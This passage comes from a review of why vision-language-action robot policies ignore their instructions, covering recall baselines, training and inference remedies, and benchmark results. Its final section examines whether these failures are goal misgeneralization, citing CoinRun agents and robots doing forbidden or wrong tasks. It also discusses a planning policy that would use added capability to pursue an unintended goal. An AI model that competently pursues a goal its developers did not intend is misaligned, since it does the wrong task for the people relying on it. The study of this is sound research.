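The first term measures how well the stored frame matches the current one. The second lowers the score if the stored instruction ℓᵢ differs from the current instruction ℓ, where u converts text into a list of numbers and λ sets the size of the penalty. HAVM then averages the stored commands, giving more weight to better matches:

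A = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ, with w = softmax(βγ)

β sets how many stored frames the robot averages over, from many when β is small to almost one when it is large. The robot carries out eight commands before looking again. A small trained network can correct the average, but on LIBERO this raised the success rate only from 92.1% with recall alone to 92.2%.

An even simpler method, which found the nearest demonstration and replayed its commands without observing the scene again, still succeeded in 70% of trials. Pure replay is therefore enough to succeed on standard LIBERO most of the time. A method that also recalls demonstrations but observes the scene regularly comes within about five percentage points of OpenVLA-OFT's average. The gap is wider on Long, where this method scored 81.3% and OpenVLA-OFT 94.5%.

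HAVM also shows that retrieving memories by instruction can work. On Goal, adding the instruction to the memory raised the success rate of recall from 8% to 94%.

Wang compared it with a fine-tuned SmolVLA. The table gives success rates in percent before and after each change.

| Change | HAVM | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Different verbs with the same meaning | 92.8 → 87.3 | 83.3 → 55.3 |
| Every object moved 6 cm | 92.9 → 53.5 | 79.0 → 35.9 |

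HAVM still succeeded more than half the time after a 6 cm shift, so some success with displaced objects doesn't rule out recall. A robot can adjust its reach by switching to a recording that better matches the new image. π0.5's success at following a 10 cm shift is therefore good evidence that it isn't replaying a fixed path, but weaker evidence that it represents the object as something to pursue.

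However, recall has a limited range. In a separate simulated task where two arms hand over a cube, HAVM succeeded from only 2 of 338 starting positions outside the area covered by its demonstrations.

These results show that a high LIBERO score requires nothing more than recall, but not that VLA models work like HAVM internally. The verb test supports a similar conclusion about language. The policy that looks up stored instructions handled rewording better than the VLA model did, even though it cannot follow a new instruction that differs substantially from the 40 in its memory.

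## Training and inference methods that make policies use the instruction

Each proposed remedy is based on a suspected cause, so its results are also evidence about that cause. If a policy ignores its instruction because the training scene always revealed the task, training it on several tasks in the same scene should help. If it uses the instruction to retrieve a memorized behaviour, training it on scenes where the same instruction requires different movements should help. If the network represents the instruction too weakly, amplifying the instruction's effect should help without new demonstrations.

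### New instructions for the same scene

*CAST* (2025) describes a way to add counterfactual labels to existing robot recordings. Where a recording pairs observation o with instruction ℓ and action a, the method uses a vision-language model to help create another instruction ℓ′ and an action a′ that would carry it out. The training data then contain both

(o, ℓ, a) and (o, ℓ′, a′).

Training on two examples with the same scene o but different instructions ℓ and different actions raises H(ℓ | o), the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known. A policy that sees only o can no longer fit both examples.

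The researchers compared a policy trained with counterfactual labels to an otherwise identical policy trained without them. In navigation, the ordinary policy moved competently but largely ignored language. It could follow "move between the rows of chairs", where avoiding collisions is nearly enough, but it struggled to reach named objects. In manipulation, the two policies differed most when extra objects made several tasks plausible, such as putting something in a pot or on a cloth. The ordinary policy often wavered between the two, as one would expect if it made little use of the text to choose between familiar options. The counterfactual labels doubled the success rate.

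Generated labels can be wrong, and pairing an action with the wrong instruction would train the robot to act against its instructions. The project website for *Counterfactual Labels Improve Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says human judges rated whether the labels had the right objects and motions. It also reports that only a high-capacity model benefits fully from the more varied language.

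Hou and Zhao's LangGap data likewise add new tasks to familiar LIBERO scenes. But when a scene has only two tasks, a policy can fit the data by learning which sentence goes with which movement. Hou and Zhao attributed π0.5's success on one added task to memorization.

### The same instruction in different scenes

Chen and colleagues designed their remedy, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, to make that kind of memorization fail. It keeps the instruction fixed and changes the scene and the action. Each training pair has the form

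(ℓ, o, o′, a, a′),

where a is the right action in scene o and a′ is the right action in scene o′.

For LIBERO, they built the second half of each pair from an existing demonstration. Software mirrored the object positions and the gripper's path front to back, left to right or both, and a controller then drove the simulated arm along the new path. The software recorded the arm's actual movements, because the robot's base stays in place and the arm therefore reaches a mirrored point in a different posture. It kept only the attempts that completed the task.

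Training adds up the ordinary imitation loss L_θ for both halves of a pair in the same update:

L(θ) = E[ L_θ(o, ℓ, a) + L_θ(o′, ℓ, a′) ].

The pairing guarantees only that the network can't lower its loss by learning one movement for each sentence. Nothing in this formula directly rewards following the instruction.

An early version, which paired each demonstration with its front-to-back mirror image, cut success on the Object suite's familiar tasks from 94% to 24%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the camera view, in which the most prominent objects stayed in similar parts of the image while the required movement changed. The policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone, but had no clear visual cue to use instead. Left-to-right mirroring kept success at 93%, and adding a sideways or forward shift to the front-to-back version raised it to 97%, which supports their explanation.

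In the main comparison, every condition trained π0.5 for the same number of steps with its language model frozen. The table shows percentage success rates on *LIBERO-PRO*, averaged over the four suites and three training runs.

| Training data | Familiar tasks | Positions swapped | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 95.5 | 36.3 | 21.4 |
| With mirrored demonstrations, sampled separately | 95.4 | 56.1 | 29.7 |
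| With mirrored demonstrations, sampled in pairs | 96.5 | 58.9 | 27.9 |

Most of the gain came from the new data. Pairing added nearly three points on swapped positions but did slightly worse than separate sampling on new tasks.

The larger gain, on swapped positions, is weaker evidence that the policy follows language, because a policy can pass a position swap without using the instruction. The improvement was much smaller on new tasks, which require the policy to respond to changed words. GR00T N1.7 showed a similar pattern, with its average rising from 0.9% to 19.7% on swapped positions but only from 20.2% to 24.5% on new tasks. Part of either gain may come from training on all four suites together.

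Chen and colleagues then reran their 381 behavioural tests. π0.5 carried out the changed task in 47.5% of them, up from 26.5%, and fell back on familiar behaviour in 47.2%, down from 69.3%. The earlier policy was fully fine-tuned, so the new data may not explain the whole improvement.

When the instruction on Spatial named a new destination, π0.5 completed the original placement in 29 of 30 trials before the new training and in 3 of 30 after it. When the instruction named a new object to pick up, the rate at which it completed the original task barely changed, from 73% to 70%. Every Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so neither the original nor the mirrored demonstrations required the policy to use the object's name. Destinations such as the plate or the stove do appear in different places across the data.

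### An equal number of demonstrations on a real robot

Chen and colleagues also trained three policies for a UR5e arm, each on 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box. One policy learned from 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout. The other two learned from 25 per object in each of four mirrored layouts. People set up the mirrored layouts and demonstrated the task in them by hand.

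| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, sampled in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| New positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| Unfamiliar white can in new positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans trade places | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

This experiment tests retrieval more cleanly than LIBERO does. All four objects were on the table for every fetching task, so the single-layout policy needed the instruction to score 40 out of 40 in familiar positions. It usually failed when the objects were in new positions, so it had evidently learned to use the words but not to connect them reliably to the objects.

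Wider coverage of the table could explain some of the gain when cans were in new positions, since the arm had practised reaching more places. It explains less of the gain when two cans traded places, because the single-layout policy had already learned to pick something up from each of those spots. For that test, Chen and colleagues trained separate versions of the four-layout policies without the layout that matched the swap.

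More practice on the original pairings did not have the same effect. Quadrupling the number of ordinary LIBERO demonstrations did not close the gap, and neither did reinforcement learning, in which a policy practises in simulation and is rewarded for success. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the original instructions in the original scenes, its success rate during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but its results on swapped positions and new tasks stayed within four points of their starting values in every suite.

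Some datasets already contain suitable pairs. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, for example, the same drawer, slider and switch are in different positions in different scenes. After training on existing demonstrations in pairs, π0.5 completed five instructions in a row in 76% of trials, up from 58% without pairing. Chen and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and pairing also changed how often each demonstration appeared, so the cause of the gain is uncertain.

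### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Collecting or constructing new demonstrations is expensive, so Lian and colleagues tried to get more from existing ones by changing the training objective. Their method, LangForce, starts from the same form of Bayes' rule that they use to explain the vision shortcut. Dividing both sides by p(a | o), the probability of a movement given only the scene, and taking logarithms gives a log-likelihood ratio,

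log [π(a | o, ℓ) / p(a | o)] = log P(ℓ | a, o) − log P(ℓ | o).

The left side measures how much the instruction raises the probability of a movement, and the right side how much the movement reveals about the instruction beyond what can be inferred from the scene. Lian and colleagues want training to make this quantity large.

A movement that identifies one of ten equally frequent tasks scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Where each scene has only one task, the score is zero because the movement adds no information about the instruction. A real network never predicts the instruction with complete certainty, so the objective can still affect training, but the network can't learn from it how to carry out an instruction that nobody demonstrated.

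To compute both sides, LangForce inserts 64 learnable tokens, called latent action queries, between the backbone and the action module. In this backbone each token can read only those before it. When the queries come after the images but before the instruction, they summarize the images alone. When they come after both, they can summarize the instruction too. Training uses both arrangements and combines three terms:

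L = 0.7 · L_images+text + 0.3 · L_images − 0.1 · R.

The first two terms are ordinary flow-matching losses. R stands for the ratio, which Lian and colleagues approximate by

R = log P(ℓ | o, q) − log P(ℓ | o),

where q is the set of queries that have seen only the images. They hold the second term fixed during each update, so that the network can't raise R by getting worse at predicting text. At run time they use only the arrangement with the instruction, so the method adds no computation from a second branch.

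The derivation needs the demonstrator's action, which can reveal which instruction the person received, but this approximation uses queries q that come from the images alone. The queries therefore cannot contain any information about the instruction that the images lack. Raising R may still teach them to represent objects and goals that instructions tend to mention, but R does not measure how much the action depends on the instruction.

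LangForce nevertheless raised the average on four SimplerEnv tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries without the new objective gave 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from the objective. (The paper's discussion of this comparison gives 63.5% for the full method, but its tables give 66.5%.) On 24 RoboCasa tasks, where a policy that never saw an instruction had scored about 45%, LangForce raised the average from 47.8% to 52.6%.

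In a real-robot test, an eggplant, a pepper, a carrot and a cucumber were in the same scene, so the policy needed the instruction to know which one was meant. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary version in 71. With a block whose colour was missing from the demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary version in 2. These results show that LangForce performed better on instructions that the training data made useful, and slightly better when the colour was unfamiliar. They don't show whether it could follow an instruction to do something other than the usual task in a scene.

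### Learning movements first and language second

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* proposes BayesVLA, which builds the same factorization into the policy's structure:

π(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π_prior(a | o) · L(ℓ | o, a).

The prior generates movements that make sense in the scene, and the likelihood L scores how well each one fits the instruction. For grasping, an existing model, AnyGrasp, generates many possible grasps, and a small network compares them with the text and picks one. For movements after the grasp, the researchers first train a trajectory generator on images alone. They then freeze most of it and add new layers that take the instruction as input, training these layers on demonstrations not used to train the generator.

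*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* argues that the network must use language in the second stage because it can then improve only through the new layers. The paper's own inequality limits this argument, because those layers can hardly reduce the loss where the instruction can already be inferred from the scene. Splitting training into two stages protects the language part from being overwritten, but it does not give the network a reason to use language if the data don't.

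A policy has more incentive to ignore its instruction when the image alone reveals what the instruction is. To measure this incentive, the BayesVLA researchers trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single image. The classifier's remaining uncertainty was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ on LIBERO-Object and 7.2 × 10⁻² on their own simulated dataset, where each scene held four random objects. On their dataset, BayesVLA succeeded in 84% of trials with familiar objects and 56% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π0.5. Some of this advantage came from better grasping, since the researchers found that π0.5 often interpreted the instruction correctly but misaligned its grasp.

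On LIBERO-Object, BayesVLA scored 99% on the familiar tasks but only 10% when the instruction named a new target. The paper reports new-target scores of 1% for π0.5 and 0% for π0 and OpenVLA. These tests were run on LIBERO-PRO before Chen and colleagues documented its instruction error, so the policies may have received the old instructions. With the corrected code, an ordinary π0.5 scored 11% on the same suite. BayesVLA's apparent tenfold lead is therefore not good evidence for its factorization.

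### Protecting the backbone's knowledge of language

Policies may also fail to follow instructions because the pretrained backbone forgets some of what it learned. A new action module begins with random weights, and as it learns, its errors also change the backbone it is attached to. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues propose blocking those changes. The backbone learns from discrete movement codes and from ordinary images and text, while the action module learns to turn the backbone's output into smooth movements without changing the backbone.

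Fine-tuning can cause forgetting. When Lian and colleagues gave their ordinary fine-tuned policy a mathematics problem, it produced repetitive gibberish, while the LangForce version solved the problem.

But keeping the knowledge doesn't ensure that the robot will act on it. Chen and colleagues froze the language model in their main comparison, so fine-tuning could not damage it. The policy trained on the original demonstrations still completed only 21.4% of new tasks, compared with 25.6% for the official π0.5, whose language model had been fine-tuned. The two policies differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that freezing is harmful, only that an intact language model is not enough. Jiang and colleagues' probes lead to the same conclusion, since they could still recover the requested object after ordinary fine-tuning.

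### Practising words and movements without images

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, remove the images from part of the training. They first tested a small policy that had learned short movements from instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". In each of 100 cases, they kept the instruction and the robot's joint positions the same but changed the images, then checked whether the arm moved in the instructed direction rather than away from it.

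| Images | Moved in the instructed direction | Average cosine similarity to the demonstrated direction |
|---|---|---|
| From the same moment as the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| Removed | 63% | 0.16 |
| From another moment in the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

The 35% score is below the 50% expected from choosing a direction at random, so images from the opposite movement must have made the arm move away from the instructed direction more often than not. Confusion from missing or mismatched images wouldn't by itself explain a score below chance.

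Lin and colleagues cut 9,560 recordings from the DROID dataset into short segments to strengthen the link between words and movements. A vision-language model proposed the boundaries and a simple instruction for each segment, and people kept 33,116 of its 56,899 proposals. The segments averaged 46 frames, compared with 288 for the original recordings, so the policy received an instruction for each small movement instead of one sentence for a long task. In the first stage of training, the policy's only inputs were the instruction and the joint positions. It learned to use images later, when the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary demonstrations.

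For a fair comparison, the table includes a policy trained on the same short segments with images. It gives average success rates in percent.

| First stage of training | LIBERO | MetaWorld | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 69.7 | 38.3 |
| Segments with images | 94.4 | 79.8 | 48.3 |
| Segments without images | 95.3 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| Both, mixed together | 95.8 | 87.5 | 83.3 |

The real-robot result is the most relevant. From the same starting scene, the robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine squares. If the targets were equally frequent, a robot that chose at random and made no physical mistakes would average 23% success across the three tasks. A policy must therefore use the instruction to succeed more than 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues ran only 60 trials per policy. They also did not report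 how often the robot chose the wrong target, so part of the improvement may come from better movement rather than better target choice.

After practising without images, the policy moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases. Comparing this with the 35% in the first experiment overstates the improvement, because the new test also withheld the images. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the test with conflicting images after fine-tuning, which could have made the policy dependent on images again. Practice without images also cannot teach the robot which object on the table is the milk.

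### Amplifying the instruction while the robot is running

Counterfactual action guidance, by Fang and colleagues, leaves the original policy unchanged. Before each chunk of movements, the robot computes one action with the instruction, a_c, and one without it, a_u. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_u + ω(a_c − a_u).

With ω = 0 the robot uses only the images, and with ω = 1 it behaves as usual.

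Suppose the soup is on the right and the milk on the left. Without an instruction, the policy would move 4 cm to the right. When told to take the milk, it still moves right, but by only 1 cm. Counting movement to the right as positive, a guidance scale of 1.5 gives

a = 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5,

which is half a centimetre to the left. A scale of 3 gives −5, or 5 cm to the left. If the instruction made no difference, a_c would equal a_u and no scale would help. The method also magnifies differences that have nothing to do with the meaning of the text, and Fang and colleagues found that too large a scale made the robot clumsy. They settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

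The paper obtains a_u either by giving the same policy a blank instruction or by training a separate policy on images alone. The table gives averages on LIBERO-CF, the paper's target-replacement benchmark, as percentages of trials.

| Policy | Source of a_u | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No guidance | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
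| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank instruction | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Separate policy | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |
| π0 | No guidance | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0 | Blank instruction | 31.9 | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| π0 | Separate policy | 37.3 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5 | Blank instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5 | Separate policy | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Guidance was much better at stopping policies from doing the original task than at getting them to do the instructed one. Guidance with a separate policy lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the original task by 37.6 percentage points but raised its success rate on the instructed task by only 1.7 points. For π0.5, the original task's rate fell by 24.7 points and the instructed task's rose by 8.5. A drop in success on the original task is therefore poor evidence that a policy is following the instruction unless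 success on the instructed task also rises.

The separate policy probably worked better because a blank instruction can disrupt a network as well as remove information. However, it nearly doubled memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 GB, and raised the time to compute a chunk from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

Image generators use similar guidance, and their developers usually prepare the models for it by randomly deleting the text during training. When Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5, its success rate on CF-Spatial fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, while its completion rate for the original task rose from 56.9% to 86.5%. Deleting the instruction in scenes with one habitual task appears to have further trained the policy to do that task without an instruction.

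A few relevant demonstrations can help at least as much as guidance. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four rarely trained tasks and ran each task ten times on a real robot.

| Demonstrations of each task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/40 | 8/40 |
| 1 | 8/40 | 20/40 |
| 2 | 22/40 | 30/40 |

With guidance but no demonstrations, all eight successes came from one task, putting a cup on a plate. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't give a policy a skill it lacks.

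*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* uses residual steering, which also subtracts what the scene alone suggests, and combines it with training on many rewordings of the instructions. Its tests with masked words measure whether a policy can cope with damaged text, not whether it can choose a new target.

Attention recalibration instead increases the network's attention weights on instruction tokens during a trial. It was proposed alongside ICBench for instructions that the scene contradicts, where the robot can often do well just by not acting. The method assumes that attention to text tokens measures the text's influence. In π0.5, image tokens also carry information about the instruction, so shifting attention away from them could weaken the instruction's influence.

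### Which diagnosis the gains support

The methods differ in the resources they require and in how directly their developers tested whether policies follow instructions. The last column shows success on familiar tasks, as a measure of the remaining gap.

| Method | What it requires | Most relevant result | Familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Generated instructions and actions, retraining | Success doubled when extra objects were present | – |
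| Equivariant Counterfactual Training | Demonstrations in altered scenes, retraining | New tasks: 21% → 28% | 96% |
| LangForce | Retraining with a new objective | Four vegetables in one scene: 59% → 81% | 83% (one block of a familiar colour) |
| BayesVLA | A separate movement generator, two-stage training | New targets on Object: 10% | 99% |
| LA4VLA | Relabelled segments, an extra training stage | Shared scenes on a real robot: 48% → 82% | 95% (LIBERO) |
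| Counterfactual action guidance | A second prediction for every chunk | Instructed tasks on LIBERO-CF: 13% → 22% | 97% (without guidance) |

The large improvements for LangForce and LA4VLA come from scenes where the fine-tuning demonstrations already made the instruction necessary. When researchers asked for a new task in a scene that also had a familiar task, success stayed far below the rate for the familiar task. Chen and colleagues' best average success rate on new LIBERO tasks was about 34%, from a fully fine-tuned version of π0.5.

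The training evidence favours the explanation that narrow demonstrations leave the role of the instruction undetermined. Policies improved most on the distinctions the new data required them to make, and more training on the old pairings hardly helped. After training on mirrored scenes, π0.5 stopped carrying the bowl to its old destination but still picked up the bowl when asked for something else. Negation also depends on what the training covers, since the extra layers that made π0.5 obey "not" on NegaBench were trained on the same instructions used in the test.

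Narrow demonstrations can cause more than one kind of failure. The single-layout UR5e policy needed the instruction and used it, but associated it with places, as the retrieval explanation predicts. Guidance worked on π0.5, which would have been impossible if the text had made no difference to the network. This supports the view that an instruction can affect the network too weakly to control the arm. With guidance, OpenVLA-OFT completed hardly any more tasks, even at twice the scale. That result is closer to what one would expect from a policy that ignores its instruction or lacks the movement it needs.

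Nobody has yet compared these remedies on the same policy and target-replacement benchmark. Researchers could train the same model on CAST-style pairs, on mirrored scenes, and on both, keeping the total number of demonstrations equal. If each kind of data fixed only the failure it targets, the policy would need both kinds to learn to identify its target from the instruction and locate it in the scene.

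## Whether this is goal misgeneralization

A robot that neatly puts the soup in the basket when told to fetch the milk is still skilled, but it has done the wrong task. This looks like goal misgeneralization, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as an AI model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. More precise definitions disagree about what else is required.

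### Three definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the term for agents that learn from rewards. Training rewards the agent according to an intended objective, R. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a changed environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little of that reward, apparently because it is optimising a different objective, R′. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible.

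To make this distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. Either an agent with some objective R produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule d that has no objective:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

η is the prior probability of each objective or rule. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agent(τ) is larger than p_device(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues calculated both sums in a small grid world. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old location counted as an agent with a probability of 0.9999. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it can't settle the question for a robot.

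*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to any learning system. It defines a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well in a given setting. The model need not represent the goal internally or desire it. However, it must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The paper provisionally takes this to mean that the model could be tuned to perform the task well with little training compared with learning from scratch.

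*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization from goal misgeneralization more informally. A policy with capability misgeneralization acts incompetently outside its training conditions, while one with goal misgeneralization competently advances a high-level goal its developers did not intend. The paper uses a stronger term, "internally-represented goals", only for policies that consistently choose what to do by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes they favour.

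### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which provides the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

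In training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end always earned the same reward. The same ambiguity arises for a robot when a scene always appears with one task.

| | CoinRun | A scene with one demonstrated task |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Get the coin | Do what the instruction asks |
| Rival goal | Get to the right-hand end | Put the soup in the basket |
| Why training can't separate them | The coin is always at the end | The instruction always asks for the soup |
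| Test that separates them | Move the coin | Ask for the milk |
| Typical failure | Runs past the coin | Fetches the soup |

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident on its way to the end. A blank instruction is the closest equivalent for a robot, because it removes the cue that should set the goal. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded nearly as often on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the normal one.

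The analogy is limited because a robot has to work out what a sentence refers to, whereas a CoinRun agent only has to recognise a coin. The robot can therefore fetch the wrong thing because it misread the request, a failure that can't occur in CoinRun.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The levels already varied widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin had always been at the end. But a few exceptions are not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

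### Four criteria for a robot policy

When told to take another object on LIBERO-Object, FastWAM almost always completed the original task, so it had clearly kept its skill. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the policy be capable of the instructed task. Hou and Zhao's result fits this requirement well, because π0.5 learned a new task from 56 demonstrations, although they did not compare this with training from scratch. SmolVLA does not meet the requirement when objects can be anywhere on the table, because it then rarely grasps anything.

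**Behaviour that fits another goal.** A low score on the intended goal does not show whether an agent is pursuing a rival goal or is just incapable. To tell these apart, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measures how well its game-playing agents do on the suspected rival goal in levels where the two goals conflict. Fang and colleagues score each trial against the original task for the same purpose. OpenVLA-OFT clearly meets the criterion, since it usually completed the original task and almost never the instructed one. π0 is less clear, because it completed neither task in at least 45% of trials.

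A robot can also pursue a task without completing it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* examines trials in which a policy completed a valid task but failed when the instruction was made impossible or contradictory. Across eight policies, the arm still moved 59% to 74% as far towards the original objects as in the matching valid trial, and its movements were 13% to 37% weaker. The paper calls this "Failed Persistence", but cautions that the failures varied widely and not all fit the description.

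**Training data that could not separate the goals.** LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long suites meet this criterion almost by construction. The Goal suite does not, because its ten tasks share a scene. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, confirmed that policies learn to tell those tasks apart. They started two versions of GR00T N1.7 from the starting states of one Goal task and gave them the instruction for another. The two versions did the instructed task in 92% and 96% of episodes, and the task the starting state came from in less than 1%. But the Goal demonstrations still cannot separate a grounded policy from one that retrieves a memorized behavior for each instruction.

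CoinRun agents had to get past enemies to reach the wrong place, so it is natural to say they were trying to get there. The evidence that robots pursue a goal in this way is weaker. π0.5 adjusted its reach when an object had moved 10 cm, even when it was the wrong object, but a policy that only recalls demonstrations can make some adjustments too. No one appears to have blocked the arm's path to the familiar object, or taken the object out of the gripper, to see whether the robot would find another way to get it.

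### Researchers who use the term for robots

Most studies of VLA models don't describe these failures as goal misgeneralization. The clearest exception is *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026), which calls a VLA model competently executing a task the operator excluded "an embodied instance of goal misgeneralization".

When given prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" in LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials and completed no task in the other 25. In 92 cases with matching tasks and starting states, it did the task 76 times when forbidden to and 81 times when told to, a difference that chance could explain.

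Goal misgeneralization describes this result reasonably well. The robot acted competently, and its behaviour was consistent with the goal "do the task that the sentence mentions". None of the ten fine-tuning instructions contained a negation, so the demonstrations could not have ruled that goal out. Information about the word "not" was still present in the network as late as layer 28, where a simple classifier could tell it from a neutral insertion with 76% balanced accuracy. But the network's representation of the forbidden task stayed strong.

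Another of their experiments fits the definition less well. When they changed the instruction during a trial, OpenVLA completed the new task in 99 of 285 trials, a wrong task in 23, and no task in the remaining 163. Some of those 163 may have been unfinished attempts at the old task, but the results do not show competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The same model can therefore meet the definition in one test and mostly not meet it in another.

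### Imitation, lookup and blank instructions

These policies learned by imitation and never received a reward, so a strict reading of Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization excludes them. Shah and colleagues' definition does not, because it concerns training feedback that was correct but left more than one goal possible. Their examples include a flight-booking assistant that learns from a user's past choices and an image classifier that detects snow instead of wolves. The robots' demonstrations were correct in this sense, since they all showed the requested task.

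However, demonstrations don't define the correct response to a request that nobody demonstrated, whereas CoinRun's reward function still scores behavior correctly when the coin moves. If a robot is asked for milk and fetches soup, only the developers' intention makes that wrong. That intention is obvious for a simple request to fetch an object, so the objection has little force in such cases.

The second, more serious objection is that "do what is usual here" may describe a lookup, in which the scene or the sentence triggers a stored behaviour, rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues class a memorized route as a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' definition can still count a lookup as goal misgeneralization, because it considers only behaviour. This risks calling any repeated behaviour a goal, so they require a non-trivial task on which the model does almost as well as possible.

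Attributing a goal is more useful if it predicts something new. To test whether their CoinRun agent aimed to move right or to reach the wall at the end, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test on robots by checking where the gripper first closed. π0.5 mostly went to the requested object's usual place, where something else now stood. "Take whatever is where the milk used to be" is a strange goal, and a lookup guided by vision explains the behaviour more naturally.

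There is also no good evidence that these policies have goals in Ngo and colleagues' stronger sense. World-action models come closest, because they learn to predict future images. But their tendency to fetch the original object does not show that they compare predicted outcomes and choose the one they favour.

Blank instructions are a different problem because they leave the robot with no instructed goal to violate. Jang and colleagues disagree, arguing that a robot without an instruction should stay still. They ran six policies with a blank instruction for 200 LIBERO-Goal episodes each, and the robot moved in every episode. Five of the policies completed one of the ten tasks in between 30.5% (FastWAM) and 94.0% (π0.5) of episodes.

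Staying still is a reasonable requirement, but every training demonstration showed a robot doing a task, and some developers even delete the moments when the robot is motionless. The failure is therefore closer to an incomplete specification than to a goal that generalized badly. The behaviour was also less consistent than one would expect from a single wrong goal. Each policy favoured one or two tasks, but the outcome from a given starting state often changed with the random seed.

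### Underspecification and shortcut learning

Chen and colleagues call the problem underspecification, a term they take partly from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training set underspecifies a model if several different rules fit it equally well. *APT* (2026), which proposes a way to pre-train the action module, instead describes the problem as visual shortcut learning.

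These descriptions are compatible with goal misgeneralization. Underspecification is a property of the training data, a shortcut is the cue the policy came to rely on, and goal misgeneralization is the resulting behavior. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as part of the wider problem of robustness, which also includes models that behave randomly.

Underspecification covers more of the evidence than goal misgeneralization does, because it also includes policies that freeze or flail when the input is unfamiliar. But because it includes such different behaviors, it is little help in predicting what a robot will do. Goal misgeneralization fits only some of the results.

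| Policy and test | What happened | Description that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, asked for another object on Object | Completed the original task in 95.0% of trials | Goal misgeneralization, if a little tuning would teach the new task |
| OpenVLA, forbidden to do a Goal task | Did it in 79% of trials | Goal misgeneralization under the behavioural definition |
| π0.5, asked for an object that had moved from its usual place | Went to the usual place in 157 of 200 trials | Retrieval guided by vision |
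| OpenVLA, given a new Goal instruction during a trial | Completed no task in 57% of trials | Capability failure or unfinished pursuit |
| π0, with 80% of the words masked | Succeeded in 7.8% of trials | Capability failure |
| SmolVLA, given a blank instruction on Goal | Completed any task in 2.5% of episodes | No clear goal |

### Why the label matters in practice

Better training in manipulation should help a robot that lacks skill, but it may not help one that competently does the wrong task. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a robot can do something from whether it should.

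Ngo and colleagues illustrate the point with a policy that plans ahead, using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to evaluate those results. Better predictions make the policy more capable, but if its evaluations are biased, it uses that added capability to pursue the wrong goal.

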